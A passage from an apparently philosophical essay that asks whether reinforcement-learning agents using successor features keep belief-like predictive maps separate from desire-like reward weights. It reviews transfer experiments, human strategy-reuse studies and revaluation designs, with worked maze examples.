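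Haas also reports that Juechems and Summerfield suggest people set goals for themselves, such as getting married or going to graduate school, and that reward is a by-product of working out how far away those goals are. If so, a person's reward weights would follow from goals they already had. Haas then proposes that philosophers might eventually replace the everyday notion of desire with reward and expected value. They would then no longer need to ask whether the weights are really desires.

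Butlin holds that to be an agent with goals, a system must have learned to produce some of its outputs because of what they make possible later. A Q-learner qualifies, although it has no separate store of desires, so having goals doesn't require anything like w. The right dispositions aren't enough without this history. Someone could use supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples of correct outputs, to train a network to copy every choice a reinforcement learner makes. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because its training was not sensitive to what its outputs lead to. If Butlin is right, finding a list of weights inside a system doesn't by itself show that the system has ends, because that also depends on how it came to act as it does.

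Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of brain-like AI, comes closest to the split between ψ and w. In Byrnes's model of the brain, learned predictors assess each plan that comes to mind, for instance by estimating how likely it is to lead to eating. A simpler system then rates how desirable the plan is, given the state of the body. It makes plans that lead to eating more appealing when the person is hungry and less appealing when they are overfull. The prediction "this plan leads to eating" is the same in both cases, but it motivates the person only when they are hungry. Byrnes mentions a weighted average as one way to combine such predictions, and notes that changing the weights in an artificial agent would immediately change its long-term plans.

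Hunger may be a poor model for desire, however. In *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, Butlin (2017) argues that hunger is a basic drive, and that drives and desires influence action in different ways. His evidence comes from experiments on incentive learning, in which animals learn what an outcome is worth to them. If Butlin is right, a weight on food that rises and falls with hunger might represent a drive, or its effect, instead of a desire for food.

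Byrnes also doubts that there is any deep distinction in the brain between final and instrumental preferences, which is a problem for premise 4. When Byrnes's smartphone was new, taking it out appealed only as a way to check Twitter. After a while, reaching for the phone became appealing in itself, and Byrnes would do it without any idea why. Byrnes still calls this an instrumental preference because of how it arose, but checking Twitter is no longer part of the plan.

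The same thing could happen to w, depending on how the agent learns it. If the agent learns its weights from immediate rewards, and holding the phone brings none, the weight on holding it stays at zero however often Twitter follows. But an agent that learns its weights from errors in its value estimates may raise the weight on holding the phone to account for the unexpected reward, before its map links the phone to Twitter. The weight would then reflect something the agent came to value for its consequences. Premise 4 therefore needs a condition on how the agent learned w.

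### What would test the premises

A machine's program determines whether it computes value as ψ·w. With people, experimenters have to infer ψ and w from choices. One clue is whether people adapt faster to a change in what an outcome is worth than to a change in the routes to it.

A researcher could test premise 2 by letting two agents that want different things learn the same maze, then comparing their maps. If the maps differ, each may be accurate about its own agent's behaviour and still reflect what that agent wanted. To test premise 3, the researcher could instead keep an agent's map fixed, give the agent new weights, and see how well it pursues the new ends.

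Premise 4 depends partly on where the features come from. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) describes an approach in which an agent's goals and its representations of the world shape each other. If they do, some valuing may take place before the agent has any weights. A further test would be to find a feature that has always led to something rewarding, break the connection, let the agent relearn its map, and see whether the feature still has a positive weight.

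## Transfer experiments: new weights on an old map

If an agent's map and weights are separate and someone changes only the weights, the agent should pursue its new ends well from the next step. Engineers have often run tests of this kind, though for the practical purpose of building agents that can take on a new task without learning everything again. They call this transfer.

Multiplying an old map by new weights gives the value of the old policy under those weights, but that policy may be a bad one to follow. An agent that has only ever looked for water can work out exactly how little food its usual route will bring without learning how to find more. Barreto and colleagues therefore had their agents store maps for several policies and choose among them by a method called generalised policy improvement.

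### Choosing among old policies

Suppose an agent has learned several policies on earlier tasks and stored a map ψᵢ for each policy πᵢ. When it gets new weights w, it chooses an action in three steps.

1. It computes ψᵢ(s, a)·w for every stored policy and every available action.
2. It gives each action the highest value that the action has under any of the policies.
3. It takes the action with the highest score.

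In symbols, the new policy is

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a)·w

where argmaxₐ means the action that makes the expression largest. The agent repeats the calculation in every state, so it can follow one old policy for a while and then switch to another.

Take a corridor of three squares, with the agent in the middle, water on the left and food on the right. The agent can take each of them once, and taking one doesn't end the trip. It learned one policy with the weights (1, 0), which goes to the water and then stays put. It learned another with the weights (0, 1), which goes to the food and stays put. Now its weights change to (1, 0.8). Each map covers both possible first steps, with its policy taking over after that. With γ at 0.9, the maps and values at the start are:

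| | Left first | Right first |
|---|---|---|
| Water policy | (1, 0), worth 1 | (0.81, 1), worth 1.61 |
| Food policy | (1, 0.81), worth about 1.65 | (0, 1), worth 0.8 |

The highest value is 1.65, so the agent steps left and drinks. From there the water policy would bring nothing more, but the food policy would reach food in two steps, which is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The agent turns back and eats, for a total of about 1.65, although it has never practised collecting both water and food. Following only the water policy would have brought 1, and following only the food policy would have brought 0.8.

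Barreto and colleagues prove that this method never does worse than the best of the stored policies, apart from a penalty for inaccurate values. If no stored value is wrong by more than ε, then for every state and action

Q^π(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Q^πᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ)

The reason is clearest when the value estimates have no errors. An agent that uses generalised policy improvement for one step, and then follows whichever stored policy is best from there, does at least as well as one that follows any single stored policy from the start, since sticking with that policy is among its options. Letting it choose again on the second step, the third and so on can't make it do worse, and an agent that chooses again at every step is following the new policy. With errors, the agent may pick an action whose value it has overestimated. At γ = 0.9, errors of 0.05 could leave its expected return up to 1 below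 that of the best stored policy.

The theorem extends Richard Bellman's classic result about improving a single policy. It adds little in ordinary training, where each new policy is better than all the earlier ones, so the agent can discard the old policies. It becomes useful when the rewards change, because a policy that was inferior on the last task may suit the next one.

### How much a nearby task guarantees

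Doing as well as the best old policy is no great achievement if all the old policies are bad for the new task. Barreto and colleagues' other theorem compares the agent with the best possible policy for the new weights, Q*. It assumes that each stored policy is optimal for the weights wⱼ with which the agent learned it:

Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φₘₐₓ minⱼ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

Here φₘₐₓ is the maximum length of the feature vector, and minⱼ‖w − wⱼ‖ is the distance from the new weights to the nearest old ones. An agent should do well on a task if it has already solved a similar one, and the theorem quantifies how well.

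Suppose γ is 0.9, the features have length at most 1, the stored values are exact, and the new weights are a distance of 0.1 from weights the agent has already trained on. Then 2/(1 − γ) is 20, and the agent loses at most 20 × 0.1 = 2.

This guarantee is loose. If the weights also have length at most 1, no step can bring a reward above 1 and no total can exceed 10, so the agent might lose a fifth of the most it could ever earn after a small change of weights. At a distance of 1, the bound is 20, which is the whole range from −10 to 10, so it rules nothing out. In the corridor, the new weights were 0.8 from the nearest old ones, so the bound allows a loss of 16, but the agent lost nothing because drinking first and then eating is the best possible behavior there.

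The bound is loose partly because the proof counts only what the agent gets by reusing the policy from the nearest old task, and leaves out any gain from switching between policies. It also covers the worst case for rewards. Changing the weights by 0.1 changes the reward on any step by at most 0.1, and therefore any total by at most 1. In the worst case, the best possible total rises by 1 while the old policy's total falls by 1, so the gap between them grows by 2.

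An unlucky agent can come close to this, however. Suppose a cold passage joins a cold room to a warm room, and a warmth feature is 1 in the warm room and −1 everywhere else. The agent's weight on warmth has always been 0, and its only stored policy is to stay in the cold room, or return there from anywhere else. Now the weight rises to 0.1. Staying is worth −1, and moving to the warm room for good would be worth 0.8. But the warm room is two steps away, and the map is computed as if the agent will turn back after any first step. Setting out therefore also scores −1, so an agent that breaks ties by staying put will get 1.8 less than it would have by moving.

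The bound also requires that the features can express the new reward exactly. Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, extend it to any reward function by adding a penalty for the part of the reward that the features cannot express. If shade is worth 0.05 a step to an agent that has no feature for shade, the bound rises by 20 × 0.05 = 1.

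### Four rooms and a robot arm

Barreto and colleagues first tried the method in a simulated space divided into four rooms. The agent started in one room and earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the farthest. On the way it could pick up any of 12 objects in three classes. Every 20,000 steps the experimenters redrew the reward for each class at random between −1 and 1, so an object worth collecting in one task might be worth avoiding in the next. The agent went through 250 tasks. It was told when the task changed, but it had to learn the new weights from the rewards it received. It started a new map for each task and kept the old ones.

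They compared the successor-feature agent with two others. One was a Q-learner that learned every task from scratch. The other used probabilistic policy reuse, which sometimes follows an old policy and favours those with the highest returns so far on the current task. Policy reuse improved on the Q-learner's average return by around 100 per cent, and the successor-feature agent improved on policy reuse by more than 100 per cent.

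These averages include whatever each agent learned during a task, so they don't isolate the effect of putting new weights on old maps. The agent's early steps in a task show it more clearly. After 200 of the 20,000 steps, the agent already had a good estimate of the new rewards. Combining this estimate with its old maps gave it useful values well before it had a good map for the new task.

Barreto and colleagues also ran the agent with generalised policy improvement switched off, so it carried over only its latest map. It still started ahead of policy reuse, but the two ended up performing equally well. With generalised policy improvement switched on, the agent stayed ahead. Most of its lasting advantage therefore came from having many old policies to choose from, rather than from splitting value into two parts.

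In the versions described so far, the experimenters supplied features that predicted the rewards exactly, one for each class of object and one for the goal. In other versions, the agent had to learn its features from data that a Q-learner had collected in the first 20 tasks. It earned no reward during those tasks, but afterwards it reached good performance faster than the agent with exact features. Barreto and colleagues suggest that it improved faster because the learned features were active almost everywhere, which gave the agent something to learn from on nearly every step. The exact features were zero unless the agent was touching an object or the goal. Performance also declined only gradually when the features were made imperfect by random noise or by extra objects that never brought any reward.

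In the other experiment, a simulated robot arm with two joints had to move its tip to one of 12 targets. The agent trained on four of them, for 200,000 steps each. This time the experimenters supplied the weights, which were 1 for the current target and 0 for the other 11. Each feature measured how close the tip was to one target, so the maps from the four training tasks also included predictions about the other eight targets. The agent quickly reached near-optimal performance on each training target. While practising one target, it also got better at the rest, including the eight it never trained on.

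This is the cleaner test, because the agent had no policy of its own for those eight targets and improved on them by using maps it had learned while pursuing other ends. The theorem can't explain this success. Any two of these tasks have weights about 1.41 apart, so at the γ of 0.9 used here the bound is at least 28, though no total could exceed 10. The layout probably helped, since a movement towards one target often brings the arm near another. The distance between two sets of weights can thus be a poor guide to whether an old policy will serve a new end.

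These are the founding results. Many newer agents replace the library of separate maps with a single task-conditioned map, which takes a description of the task as an input, partly because it is faster. As Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, searching through stored policies takes longer the more of them there are, whereas an agent that takes the reward as an input needs only one calculation. Some newer agents still use libraries. In *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent chooses among stored policies in this way.

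### People choosing under new weights

Tomov, Schulz and Gershman (2021) looked for the same method in people. According to Carvalho and colleagues, participants made two choices in a row to reach a final state, and each state had its own set of features. Before every trial they saw the weights, which changed from task to task while the routes stayed the same. For example, a person might train on some tasks in which they are hungry and others in which they are groggy, then face a task in which they are hungry, groggy and looking for fun.

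Each participant had a single trial on the new task. Across several experiments, people tended to follow whichever of their old policies did better under the new weights, even when a policy they had never used would have done better still. A learner with only stored action values would not produce this pattern because it cannot take new weights into account, and neither would a planner with a full model, because it would find the best route.

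In a follow-up study, *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025) had 38 people play a game about stolen gems in a brain scanner. On each trial, participants saw the current prices of three kinds of gem, some of them negative, and chose one of four cities. Each city held fixed numbers of the three gems, and the profit was the sum of each number times its price. The prices were the weights and the gem numbers were the features. Participants learned the gem numbers from feedback on four sets of training prices, under which two of the cities were always the best choices. They then made choices without feedback under four new sets of prices, for which the other two cities paid the most.

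One set of new prices was (−1, 1, 1). At these prices, a city with gems (60, 200, 20), which had been a best choice in training, would bring −60 + 200 + 20 = 160. A city with gems (90, 80, 190), which had never been the best choice in training, would bring −90 + 80 + 190 = 180. Someone who considers only the two cities that had been best in training would get 160.

Participants chose one of the formerly best cities on 68.81 per cent of test trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choice. On those trials, they picked the more profitable of the two 92.86 per cent of the time. They had never seen these prices before and got no feedback, so they must have used the new prices to choose between options they already knew, rather than simply repeating old choices.

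Reuse did not reduce earnings much. Always picking the better of the two old cities would have earned 165 per trial on average, against 180 for the best choice every time and about 77 for choosing at random. Participants averaged 147. The experiment therefore shows that people will settle for a good familiar option, but not whether they would do so if much more were at stake.

The choices also have other possible explanations. People whose memory of the gem numbers in the two formerly bad cities was less accurate after the scan had tended to reuse the formerly good cities more. They may have avoided the formerly bad cities because they weren't sure what was in them. Some people may also have responded to new prices by recalling what had worked under similar prices, which would not require separate predictions and weights. On one of the four new sets of prices, choices divided evenly between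 the best city and the best of the formerly good ones, as this explanation would predict. Hall-McMaster and colleagues report that Tomov and colleagues found signs of the same strategy in a minority of their participants.

In the brain scans from test trials, activity in visual and prefrontal areas carried more information about the better of the two formerly best cities than about the city that now gave the highest reward. But Hall-McMaster and colleagues could not detect the gem numbers that participants should have been predicting for the old cities. Their method may have been too weak, since they had trained it on data from a different memory task. A predictive map would contain these gem numbers in this game, and the evidence that people used them comes only from their choices.

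### How far the parts come apart

Transfer gives premise 3 its best support so far. In the robot arm experiment, changing the weights was enough to make the agent pursue a different target, and maps it had learned for other targets helped it reach the new one. When people were given new prices, they immediately made good use of what they already knew. In both cases, what the agent pursued changed even though its predictions had not been mistaken.

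This holds only for ends that the weights can express. Carvalho and colleagues describe an agent that has learned to collect several types of object. With suitable weights it can avoid one type and value another twice as much as a third, but no fixed set of weights can specify that it should collect one type before another. An agent that wanted water before food for the sake of the order itself would need a feature for the order, or weights that changed along the way.

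The dynamics, meaning where each action leads, must also stay the same. *A New Representation of Successor Features for Transfer across Dissimilar Environments* (Abdolshah, Le and colleagues, 2021) shows that if they change, the bound on the loss gains a further term that grows with the size of the change. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) tested a task-conditioned map in grid worlds with new rewards and new dynamics. Even with the correct new weights, this map estimated values much less accurately than one that also took the dynamics as an input.

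Even when transfer succeeds, the map may still reflect what the agent valued. If each map were a neutral description of the world, one accurate map would be enough for every task. In the four rooms, the agent's lasting advantage depended on having many maps, because each described what would happen under a policy suited to different past rewards. The features may not be neutral either. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) remarks that they often represent aspects of the environment that the agent cares about.

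Barreto and colleagues' algorithm makes the maps' dependence on past weights explicit. When their agent uses an old map to choose an action on a new task, it also corrects that map. To do so, it must work out what the old policy, which was best under the old weights, would do next. The agent therefore keeps a copy of those weights alongside the map, even after it has stopped pursuing the ends they stood for.

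## What the predictive map inherits from past ends

A predictive map describes one policy, and an agent normally learns a policy that serves its current weights, so the map also reflects those weights. This is a problem for premise 2, which treats the agent's corrections to ψ like a person's corrections to a belief.

### Juice in the right-hand passage

Suppose the right passage in the small maze leads to juice as well as food, and the agent can take only one of them before the trip ends. The features are now water, food and juice, in that order, and the agent learns its policy with the weights (1, 0.2, 0). Juice is worth nothing to it, so in the right passage its policy always takes the food. With γ at 0.9, its map at the start is

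ψ(left) = (0.9, 0, 0)

ψ(right) = (0, 0.9, 0)

Now the weights change to (0.1, 0.1, 1). The old map gives each turn a value of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. Yet going right and taking the juice would be worth 0.9, ten times as much. If water were worth even slightly more than food, the agent would go left every time and never get the juice.

The map is accurate about the old policy, since an agent that follows that policy gets food when it goes right. But the 0 for juice reflects a choice the agent used to make. Juice is as easy to reach in the maze as food.

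If the agent happens to turn right, it can still get the juice. Taking it is then a single action, and an agent that tried that action once or twice early in training can predict the result. It scores juice at 1 and food at 0.1, so it takes the juice. With a learning rate of 0.5, it also changes its prediction for the right turn to (0, 0.45, 0.45), which raises the value of that turn to 0.495. The maze hasn't changed, but the agent has revised its map because its new weights led it to act differently than the map predicted.

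An agent that had the weights (0.1, 0.1, 1) from the start would have learned (0, 0, 0.9) for the right turn. So two agents can learn the same maze perfectly yet store different maps, and anyone who compared the maps could tell which agent preferred food to juice.

In a larger grid described by Carvalho and colleagues, an agent that wanders at random has an entry of 0.16 for one square on the shortest path to a goal, while an agent that takes the shortest path from the same starting square has an entry of 0.66. This second agent has entries of 0 for squares off the path, though it could easily walk to them. Carvalho and colleagues call the values that an old map gives after rewards change "a good first guess", and note that people's learning shows a similar pattern.

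### Carrying one map from task to task

Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017) noticed the problem soon after Barreto and colleagues introduced successor features. *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* describes two tasks. Each action leads to the same place in both, but two of the rewards differ. The best action in one state therefore differs between the tasks, and so does the correct prediction for the state before it. They conclude that an agent can use an old map only as a starting point, and must then adjust it to the policy that suits the new task.

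They tested this in a grid of 100 squares, with an agent that kept a single map and relearned its weights whenever the goal moved. Keeping the old map helped a lot when the start and the goal moved by one square at a time. The agent also coped when the goal moved from corner to corner, if it went back to moving almost at random after each change. It then took 34.5 steps per trip on average, compared with 99.5 for an agent that learned action values directly.

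Without this fresh exploration, an agent that moved at random on a fixed 30 per cent of steps learned to reach the goal in one corner, but ran out of time on every trip after the goal moved to another. When the goal came back to a similar place, the agent reached it easily. The old map is one possible cause of the failure. Another is that an agent that keeps returning to the old corner seldom finds the new goal, so it can't learn the new weights.

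What an agent stores affects how much its past tasks constrain it. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares two ways of simplifying a grid by treating some positions as equivalent. When the agent grouped positions by their values under the best policy for one task, it almost always ended up with a suboptimal policy on the next. When it used a grouping designed to predict rewards, it often found the best policy from little data.

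### Patience

The map also contains the discount factor, γ. Suppose an agent can have one unit of water now or two units three steps later. At γ = 0.9, the map's entries for the two options are 1 and 2 × 0.9³ ≈ 1.46, so the agent waits. At γ = 0.5, they are 1 and 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25, so it drinks now. The weight on water multiplies both entries, so no positive weight can reverse either choice.

If the later reward were food instead, an engineer could compensate for the agent's impatience by raising the weight on food, but only for one length of delay. To make an agent with γ = 0.5 value food three steps away as much as an agent with γ = 0.9 does, the engineer would have to multiply the weight by 1.8³, or about 5.8. The right factor for food one step away is 1.8, so the agent would overvalue it more than threefold.

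The discount factor γ can express either impatience or a belief about survival. Impatience seems to belong with what an agent wants rather than what it believes, and Carvalho and colleagues introduce discounting as a way of giving immediate reward priority over future reward. On the survival reading, if the trip has a 10 per cent chance of breaking off after every step, the agent has a 0.9³ chance of still being there three steps later, and 1.46 is the number of units it can expect to receive. Carvalho and colleagues offer a related interpretation, in which multiplying the entries of M by 1 − γ gives a probability distribution over the states the agent will visit, and γ sets how far ahead that distribution reaches.

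In most agents, though, γ doesn't behave like a belief, because the designer fixes it and the learning rule for ψ never changes it. An agent that has finished a million trips without interruption still discounts as before. If trips do sometimes break off, the agent already learns this through ψ, because the features it predicted do not occur. With a real risk of 10 per cent per step and γ at 0.9, the agent therefore counts the risk twice, and its prediction for the two later units falls to 2 × 0.81³ ≈ 1.06. The survival reading would fit an agent that estimated the risk from experience and set γ accordingly.

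An agent could keep patience out of its predictions by storing a separate set of expected features for every delay and applying γ only when it chooses an action. But those predictions would still describe a policy that the agent had chosen with some degree of patience.

### Several policies, or a neutral one

An agent that combines a library of policies by generalised policy improvement may avoid the mistake about the juice, but its flexibility is limited by how varied its past ends were. If juice was what it wanted most on some earlier task, one of its maps contains (0, 0, 0.9) for the right turn, and the agent gives that turn a value of 0.9. If it never wanted juice, every map in the library has a 0 in place of the 0.9.

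Di Ventura and colleagues measured this limit in a small four-room grid. They kept the number of stored policies fixed and increased the number of features, so the same few policies had to cover a wider range of possible rewards. The error from lacking a suitable policy grew.

A library makes the maps easier to regard as beliefs, because the agent can consult each one without expecting to follow the policy behind it again.

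Another remedy is to build the map on a policy that serves no particular end. If the policy is to toss a coin in the right passage, the prediction for the right turn is (0, 0.45, 0.45). With the weights (0.1, 0.1, 1), the right turn is worth 0.495 and the left 0.09, so the agent goes right and then takes the juice. Apart from γ, this map depends only on the layout of the maze and the options at each fork, so agents with quite different ends would learn the same one.

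The drawback of the coin-tossing map is that it poorly predicts what the agent will do. Suppose the weights are (0.6, 0, 1). The map gives the left turn a value of 0.54 and the right turn 0.45, so the agent goes left for water. Had it gone right, it would certainly have taken the juice, which makes the right turn worth 0.9. The error grows with the number of choices along the way. Under a coin-tossing policy, the chance of reaching a reward that lies beyond ten two-way forks is only 1 in 1,024.

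*Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* proposes a more sophisticated version as a model of decision-making in the brain. The agent has a default policy and pays a cost for departing from it. This makes it possible to calculate approximately the best policy for all later choices at once, from a map that stays useful when goals change. Leaving out discounting, the value of reaching the right passage with a coin-tossing default is

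λ log(½e^(0.1/λ) + ½e^(1/λ))

where 0.1 and 1 are the weights on food and juice, and λ sets how costly it is to depart from the default. At λ = 0.1 this comes to about 0.93, close to the full worth of the juice. A plain average of food and juice would give 0.55.

But the default policy need not be 50/50. If it came from old habits and took the juice only 1% of the time, the same formula would give about 0.54. The agent's past would then lower the value of the right passage, through a penalty that isn't among its weights. The paper attributes certain biases in people and animals, including lapses of cognitive control, to this kind of reuse.

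*Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops a feature-based form of this method and compares it with successor features in a four-room grid with several goals. When the rewards at the goals changed, the method directly gave the best policy, taking into account the penalty for leaving the default. Successor features guarantee only a policy as good as those in the library. The method applies only when rewards change at the states where a trip ends, because the map itself includes the rewards of all other states. By design, then, the map contains some of what the agent values.

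In *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer*, Yu and Lengyel (2026) try to make the map less dependent on any one policy by building it from longer stretches of behaviour. They report that the resulting features stay stable when a new task changes the policy.

### Maps that take the task as an input

Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, replaced the library with one network that can generalise across tasks. In the simplest version, the network receives the weights w as an input and predicts what would happen under the policy that is best for them:

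ψ(s, a, w) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …], if the agent follows π_w after taking action a in state s

π_w(s) = argmaxₐ ψ(s, a, w)·w

The value of an action is then ψ(s, a, w)·w, so the weights determine which policy the prediction is about and also score what it predicts. In the juice maze, the network's prediction for the right turn is (0, 0.9, 0) when w is (1, 0.2, 0) and (0, 0, 0.9) when w is (0.1, 0.1, 1). As soon as the weights change, the agent turns right to get the juice, and its prediction changes without any new observation.

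A designer can separate the policy from the reward weights w by giving the network its own code z for the policy, so that the value is ψ(s, a, z)·w. Changing w then does not change the predictions ψ. *Robust Successor Features* notes that setting z equal to w makes the calculation equivalent to a universal value function, a network that takes a task as input and returns values directly. Nobody could tell from such an agent's values alone whether it had separate predictions and weights.

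Training can remove the separation inside the network as well. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* points out that the agent needs only ψ·w to choose an action, so programmers can train the network to get this number right without training it to predict each feature correctly. With the weights (0.1, 0.1, 1), such a network could give (9, 0, 0) for the right turn instead of (0, 0, 0.9), since both come to 0.9. It would predict nine units of water in a passage that has none, and training would never correct it. Premise 2 is false of this network, because training corrects an error in ψ only if the error makes the value wrong.

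The forward-backward method of Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, doesn't need a designer to supply the features. It trains two networks together. The forward network F takes a state, an action and a task vector z, and describes where the policy for z leads. The backward network B describes each possible destination. Together they approximate the expected discounted visits to every destination:

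M(s₀, a₀, s, a) ≈ F(s₀, a₀, z)·B(s, a) ρ(s, a), under the policy π_z

π_z(s) = argmaxₐ F(s, a, z)·z

Here ρ(s, a) is how often the pair of state and action occurs in the training data. When the agent learns what is rewarding, it works out a task vector by averaging B over the data, with each destination weighted by its reward r:

z_R = E[r(s, a)B(s, a)]

Multiplying expected visits by rewards, as in Dayan's method, gives F(s, a, z)·z_R as the value of an action under π_z. If z equals z_R, the policy always takes the action with the highest value under that same policy, which makes it optimal. This result is exact only if the approximation is exact, which in general requires at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. Practical networks have far fewer.

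The task vector acts as the reward weights and is again an input to the predictions. One trained network can serve many different ends. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, froze such networks and varied only the task vector, a list of 50 numbers. This produced many different ways of walking, finding a route and handling objects.

The training uses no rewards from real tasks, but it still involves ends. The programmers draw task vectors at random, and the network learns a policy for each. Di Ventura and colleagues therefore call the method "pseudo reward-free". In their four-room grid, a single network for all tasks predicted less accurately than separate maps for each stored policy. They also note that the single network's predictions get worse for rewards far from those it was trained on.

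The choice of training tasks affects how well the agent performs on new ones. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* shows that many random tasks are of little use for training the network, because they reward things the agent can hardly affect. Suppose the agent's possible behaviours differ along only two of 50 dimensions, with a variance of 1 along each. For a random task vector of length 1, the variance in reward between behaviours is only 2/50 = 0.04 on average, so good behaviour is hard to tell from bad. When the researchers instead drew tasks from behaviour in the data, performance on new tasks rose by 20 per cent on average.

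Another difficulty is that F must predict the results of a policy that F itself defines. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that the standard proof that such learning converges doesn't apply, and that with too few dimensions the values for some rewards can be wrong by any amount. Even in a toy world with three states and three actions, the method made clear errors after 100,000 training steps.

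Zheng and colleagues then removed the task vector from F, so that F described only the policy that had collected the data. The agent still used the task vector to choose among actions. In the toy world, this version learned its map almost perfectly within 40,000 steps. On ten groups of simulated robot tasks, it scored on average about 1.4 times as high as the original. The gain was greatest for a four-legged robot, where it scored 645 points against the original's 246, but it did worse on two of the ten groups.

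This is some of the best evidence that one map can serve many ends without taking them as an input. However, as Di Ventura and colleagues explain, the agent improves on the old policy by only one step, so it isn't guaranteed to find the best policy for a new reward. It could still make the mistake about the juice if the data came from an agent that always took the food, because the map of that agent's policy would have a 0 for juice after the right turn.

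Data from an agent with its own aims affects task-conditioned maps too. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that forward-backward networks overestimate the value of actions missing from the data. When Jeen removed every leftward move from the data for a simple maze, the trained agent failed to reach either of two goals. A version that gave low values to actions missing from the data reached both.

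Agents that collect their own data can have this problem too. In *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot that explored by pursuing random task vectors. Its experience became less varied over time, and it performed worse on new tasks. It did better when they steered it towards behaviour it had rarely tried, and the resulting policies also worked on a real robot without further training.

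Hu and colleagues also gave the robot's policy a separate score for natural movement, because the robot had been dragging its feet. For every task, the policy maximises F(s, a, z)·z plus a multiple of this score. The robot's behaviour therefore serves an end that its task vector doesn't contain.

Even the task vector may not represent the end exactly. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, report that the usual formula often gives a task vector that produces poor behaviour, because the trained networks are only approximate. They left the networks unchanged and searched for a vector that would earn more of the intended reward, which improved performance on several sets of robot tasks. Because they chose this vector for the behaviour it produces, it may no longer describe the reward accurately.

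### Beliefs about one's own conduct

A defender of premise 2 can reply that a belief about one's own future conduct is still a belief. A woman may believe that if she goes to a certain restaurant, she will order the fish. Her belief is true partly because she likes fish, but it isn't itself a liking for fish. Similarly, the agent can use the old map's entry of 0.9 for food to predict where the right turn would lead, but the entry doesn't by itself make that turn attractive.

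The reply succeeds for a map of a single policy. The agent in the juice maze revised its map only when a prediction failed, as premise 2 requires. But the premise establishes less than it seemed to. The prediction failed because the weights had changed, so the map depends on the weights in a way that a plan of the maze would not.

The agent also uses this belief in a way that a person usually wouldn't. If the woman stops liking fish, she can tell that she will order something else without visiting the restaurant. An agent with a single map can't draw this conclusion. It treats its choice in the right passage as a fixed fact, like the position of the water, even though that choice will depend on weights it already has. Treating one's own conduct as fixed is sometimes wise. For example, a smoker who has decided to quit may stay home from a party because he expects that he would smoke there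 anyway. But the maze agent has no such weakness, because it would take the juice in the right passage.

A task-conditioned map supplies the missing inference. It can be seen as a large set of conditional beliefs, each about what would happen if the agent had certain ends. When the weights change, the agent uses a different belief from the same set. This keeps belief and desire separate, as long as training corrects the individual predictions and not just the values.

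The reply doesn't cover everything outside the weights that affects the agent's choices. A fixed discount factor, a penalty for leaving a default policy and a score for natural movement make some outcomes count for more than others, rather than predicting what the agent will do. In the original argument, only w was supposed to have that role.

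## Revaluation experiments in people

An agent that relies on a stored predictive map should make two characteristic mistakes. It should keep following an old route after the connections further along have changed, as the hungry agent did when the two passages swapped. It should also miss a new reward beyond a turn it never took, as another agent missed the juice. But it should adapt at once when something it already expects to reach becomes more or less rewarding. Psychologists can't inspect a person's map or weights, so they have looked for this pattern in people's choices.

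### Three kinds of change

The experiments have three phases. People first learn which route from a starting point brings the most reward. They then start partway along the routes and find that something has changed. Finally, they return to the starting point and choose again, without having travelled from there to the change. To choose well, they must combine what they just learned about the middle of the routes with what they already knew about the beginning.

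Suppose picture A leads to picture C and then to picture E, which brings a prize of 10. Picture B leads to D and then to F, which brings a prize of 1. Anyone who has learned this prefers to start at A. In a reward revaluation, the person starts at C or D and finds that E now brings 1 and F brings 10. In a transition revaluation, E and F keep their prizes, but C now leads to F and D leads to E. Both changes make B the better start by the same amount.

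Without discounting, a predictive map at A has an entry of 1 for E and 0 for F, and at B it has 0 for E and 1 for F. After the reward change, the weights on E and F are (1, 10), so A is worth 1 and B is worth 10, and the person switches to B. After the transition change, the weights are still (10, 1), but the map's entries for A and B are out of date. A therefore still seems to be worth 10, and the person keeps choosing it.

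A policy revaluation requires a choice along the way. Suppose a room has one door to a prize of 5 and another to an empty cupboard, so the person has always taken the first door. Now the cupboard contains a prize of 20. Only a reward has changed, but the map at the start has an entry near 0 for the cupboard, as it did for the juice, so the new prize adds almost nothing to the value of the route.

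| Does the learner switch to the better start? | Model-free | Predictive map | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward revaluation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Transition revaluation | No | No | Yes |
| Policy revaluation | No | No | Yes |

People may combine several ways of choosing, so the most useful evidence is a difference between conditions. In the example with the pictures, a learner who adapts fully goes from preferring A by 9 to preferring B by 9, a change of 18. An equal mix of model-based and model-free learning would change the preference by 9 in both the reward and transition conditions, while an equal mix of model-based learning and a predictive map would change it by 18 in the reward condition and 9 in the transition condition. Success after a reward change is not by itself evidence for a predictive map, because a planner would succeed too.

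### The first experiments

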